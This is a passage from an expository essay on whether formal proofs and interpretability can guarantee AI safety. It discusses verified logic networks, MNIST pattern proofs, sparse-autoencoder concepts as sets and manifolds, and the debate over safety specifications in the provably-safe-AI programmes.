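The recovered formula is still an unproved hypothesis about the network. The network approximates the logic with real-valued weights and constants, and it was trained only on inputs with two to six true variables, which make up 14,876 of the 65,536 possible inputs. If one member of every pair is true, for instance, the formula is false, but many neurons receive some positive signal and the network may get the answer wrong. Running all 65,536 inputs would show whether the network always matches the formula because, as in the max-of-four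 proofs, the right answer is defined independently of the network.

It is unclear how far this method extends. Most of the networks have one hidden layer. Training errors began to appear when the number of clauses in the formula reached the number of hidden neurons, apparently because there was no room for more codes. For deeper networks, Adler and colleagues propose splitting each weight matrix into one part that decodes the previous layer's features and another that encodes the next ones. They showed this for a network with an added embedding layer, but say that finding the decoding part after a ReLU is a significant challenge.

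The experimenters also defined what each input meant, so the meaning of "x3 and x11" follows from the definitions of x3 and x11. In the middle of a language model, the inputs to a layer have no agreed meanings, so a formula that relates one layer's features to the next layer's would only carry over any uncertainty about what the first layer's features mean.

### Digits and pathogens

Nobody has a formula for which images show the digit 1, so Geng and colleagues proved only that the network gives the label 1 to every image whose activations match their pattern. The proof is connected to actual images of the digit only through the human-labelled training images from which they derived the pattern.

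Suppose the network mistakes a certain style of 7 for a 1, and these sevens activate the same neurons as ones do. The sevens then fit the pattern, and the verifier accepts the pattern because the network does label them 1. The proof gets easier as the network makes this mistake more consistently. The pattern therefore describes how the network labels images, including its errors, and it defines the digit only to the extent that the network is right.

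Test images can provide separate evidence of how often the network is right. All 959 test images that followed the pattern were ones. If we treat these as independent samples, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.32 per cent of images from the same source that follow the pattern are other digits. This is a statistical guarantee about meaning, with people's judgment as the standard. It covers only images like those in MNIST, whereas the verifier's proof covers every possible image, most of which look like noise.

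"Pathogen" is harder because it may be impossible to identify one just by looking at the input. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis, discusses a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. The speaker estimates that this would take roughly a thousand more years of microbiology. Biologists have yet to identify about 40 per cent of the RNA in humans, and a proof would also need quantum chemistry. Even if a network had a unit that responded to every known pathogen, that would be weak evidence of how it would respond to an unknown one.

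| Concept | What settles whether an input belongs | Strongest available check |
|---|---|---|
| "x3 and x11 are both true" | a formula | proof over all inputs |
| "token that starts with b" | spelling | the whole vocabulary |
| "digit 1" | people's judgment | statistical bound for one source of images |
| "pathogen" | biology, much of it unknown | comparison with known cases |

### Concepts as sets

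One way to make the third step precise is to define a concept by the examples that belong to it. Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set C of activation vectors that an SAE receives. They compare C with the region where every unit in a chosen group is active, and define three ways the two can match.

| Relation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Detection | the region contains all of C, except perhaps a part with probability zero |
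| Separation | among the data, the region contains C and nothing else |
| Approximation | over the whole activation space, the region and C differ on a set of probability at most ε |

Detection is the condition the refusal proof needs, up to events of probability zero. Detection alone is easy to satisfy, since a unit that is always active detects every concept. Separation rules out such a unit, but only for the data considered. Approximation also takes into account the empty space around the data, where new inputs may fall.

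The main theorems are about SAEs with ReLU. Each unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where every unit in a group is active is convex. A group can separate C exactly when the smallest convex region containing C contains none of the other data and no point that the other data come arbitrarily close to. If a model represents temperatures along a straight line, one unit can separate "hot". "Mild" lies between cold and hot, so separating it takes two units, one for each boundary. No group can separate "extreme" (very cold or very hot), because any convex region that contains both ends also contains everything between them.

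Approximation has a similar limit, since a group can approximate C as closely as we like only if C is convex, ignoring parts of probability zero. If C is also smooth and rounded and lies in r dimensions, some group of at most m units has an error no larger than

A · m^(−2/(r−1)),

where A depends on the shape of C and on the probability distribution, and m is large enough. In three dimensions, halving this bound takes twice as many units. In 21 dimensions, it takes 1,024 times as many.

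These theorems assume a finite number of closed and bounded concepts that together cover all the data, and they let us choose the units' weights freely. They therefore determine whether suitable units could exist, not whether training produces them. For a trained SAE, we can test a concept C more directly by listing every unit that is active on all of C and finding the region where all these units are active together. This is the smallest region containing C that any group of units in the SAE can produce. If it also contains data outside C, no group in that SAE separates C.

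Combining units improved F1 scores in practice. For an artificial concept surrounded by others, the score rose from 0.405 with one unit to 0.887 with seven. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, it rose from 0.446 with one unit to 0.768 with five. A unit that looks polysemantic on its own can supply a boundary necessary for the group to identify a concept.

Units preserve the relations between concepts less well. Every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s", so ideally a proof about the unit for "s" would also cover the unit for "st". But in the Gemma experiment, only 0.8 per cent of 58,104 such nested pairs of concepts had units whose regions were nested in the same way. Reasoning that is valid for the concepts is therefore usually invalid for the corresponding units.

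Treating concepts as sets lets us measure a mismatch, but someone still has to specify the set. Spelling determines which words begin with a given letter, but a set of pathogens would only be a list of known cases. Treating concepts as sets also makes two concepts identical if they have the same members. If every photograph of a boat in the data shows water and every photograph of water shows a boat, the data can't determine which of the two a unit represents.

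### Concepts that lie on curves

Choosing a single direction as the internal object may itself be a mistake. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the days of the week form a circle, years a helix and colours a curved surface. These shapes, called manifolds, also affect the model's behaviour. When the researchers moved an activation vector gradually from Wednesday's position to Thursday's, the predicted day changed smoothly.

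The shape affects which concepts an SAE can separate. On a straight line, no group of units could separate "extreme" from "mild". On a circle, no point lies inside the convex region spanned by other points. By the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, a large enough group of units can therefore separate any subset of a finite set of points on the circle from the rest. One unit can separate any unbroken run of days, such as Monday to Friday.

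Bhalla and colleagues model an activation vector as a sum of a few points, each from a different manifold. The direction view is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray. They don't claim that real networks fit this model exactly, but it allows a precise definition. An SAE *captures* a manifold at precision ε if one fixed, small group of its units reconstructs every point on the manifold to within ε.

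Their theorem gives conditions for this. Suppose the manifold lies in a flat space of k dimensions, and k of the SAE's decoder vectors span that space. Suppose also that the cosine of the angle between any two decoder vectors in the whole dictionary is smaller than 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. Then, if the reconstruction error is at most λ everywhere on the manifold, the group captures the manifold at a precision proportional to λ. For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3, so every pair of decoder vectors must be more than about 70.5 degrees apart.

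The theorem is about an idealised method for choosing the active units, not the encoder that the SAE learned. The idealised method can also use negative strengths, which a ReLU SAE can't. Two units with non-negative strengths can produce only points in the wedge between their directions, so they can capture a circle only if it fits inside that wedge.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five types on layer 19 of the model. None achieved compact capture. Reconstructions kept improving as they added units well beyond the number of dimensions that each manifold occupies. They call this *dilution*, meaning that many overlapping units each cover part of the manifold. On the years manifold, some units responded to the year's final digit, while others carried information about the decade. A label such as "years ending in 7" could be right for one unit and still give a poor idea of how the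 model represents time. A proof about that unit would also leave out most of the representation.

Different SAEs found directions that matched only weakly, but when the researchers compared the SAEs on a single manifold, the SAEs assigned closely matching positions to its points. The manifold may therefore be a more stable object to prove things about than any one unit, which would help the second step of the argument.

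Bhalla and colleagues searched for manifolds without knowing them in advance by grouping units according to whether they tend to switch on together or exclude each other. This recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one that seems to represent uncertainty in scientific measurements. They call this a workaround, because units that respond to several things blur the groups. The new group's label also comes from people reading examples, so the third step is as informal as before.

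### Whether specifications can close the gap

Supporters of safety proofs want people to supply the missing meaning by writing a specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves an AI system meets the specification relative to that model. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that building AI to provably meet human requirements is the only path to controlled general AI. They expected advanced AI to make this feasible soon through its use in formal verification and mechanistic interpretability.

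Tegmark's more recent proposal, in *Provably Safe AI* (2025), avoids having to prove anything about a network's features by not deploying the most powerful networks at all. A person would write a specification, and the network would turn what it has learned into an ordinary program with a proof that the program meets the specification. A checker of about 300 lines of Python could then confirm the proof. In his group's tests, AI systems succeeded on 82 per cent of such tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean, and he expected these figures to rise quickly.

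This works well if the task has a specification, as many software tasks do. For recognising a handwritten 1, the original problem returns, because someone would have to write down what a 1 is. *Formal Verification is Overrated* doubts that explicit programs will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. If that is right, people will keep deploying networks for the tasks that are hardest to specify.

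Dalrymple's programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, has also changed direction. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) named a formally verified firewall as his leading idea for a demonstration, but described the programme's conviction in its vision as unchanged. By May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, its new director, Ammann, thought countries were less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards, and she made cybersecurity the first application. She expects that as AI takes over proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore plans tools to help people specify what they want and to find edge cases and hidden assumptions in those specifications.

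Critics think the approach fails at the specification. According to *Formal Verification is Overrated*, even with a world model and a specification, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs need complete systems of symbols and rules, which physics, chemistry and biology don't have. In a reply, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but not the conclusion. He expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, and AI systems with much greater mathematical ability.

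Greater mathematical ability makes proofs easier to find, but it doesn't establish which DNA sequences cause disease. Advances in biology could establish that, and AI may speed up those advances too. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, makes the stronger claim that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. Exact wording isn't always enough either. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that no system of machine-checkable evidence can approve every program that never performs a forbidden operation without also approving one that does.

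The two sides disagree less about what proofs can do now. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judges that current methods can't give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, but supports further work on those methods. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends formal verification for the security of AI systems and the infrastructure around them. A property such as "no program can read this key without permission" is much easier to define than "harm".

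An incomplete specification can still be useful if it errs in the safe direction. For example, a DNA synthesiser could refuse every sequence that isn't on an expert-approved list. Its makers could prove that the software follows this rule without defining "pathogen" or finding a feature for it in any network. The machine's safety would depend on whether the list contained only safe sequences, and it would refuse harmless new sequences until experts approved them.
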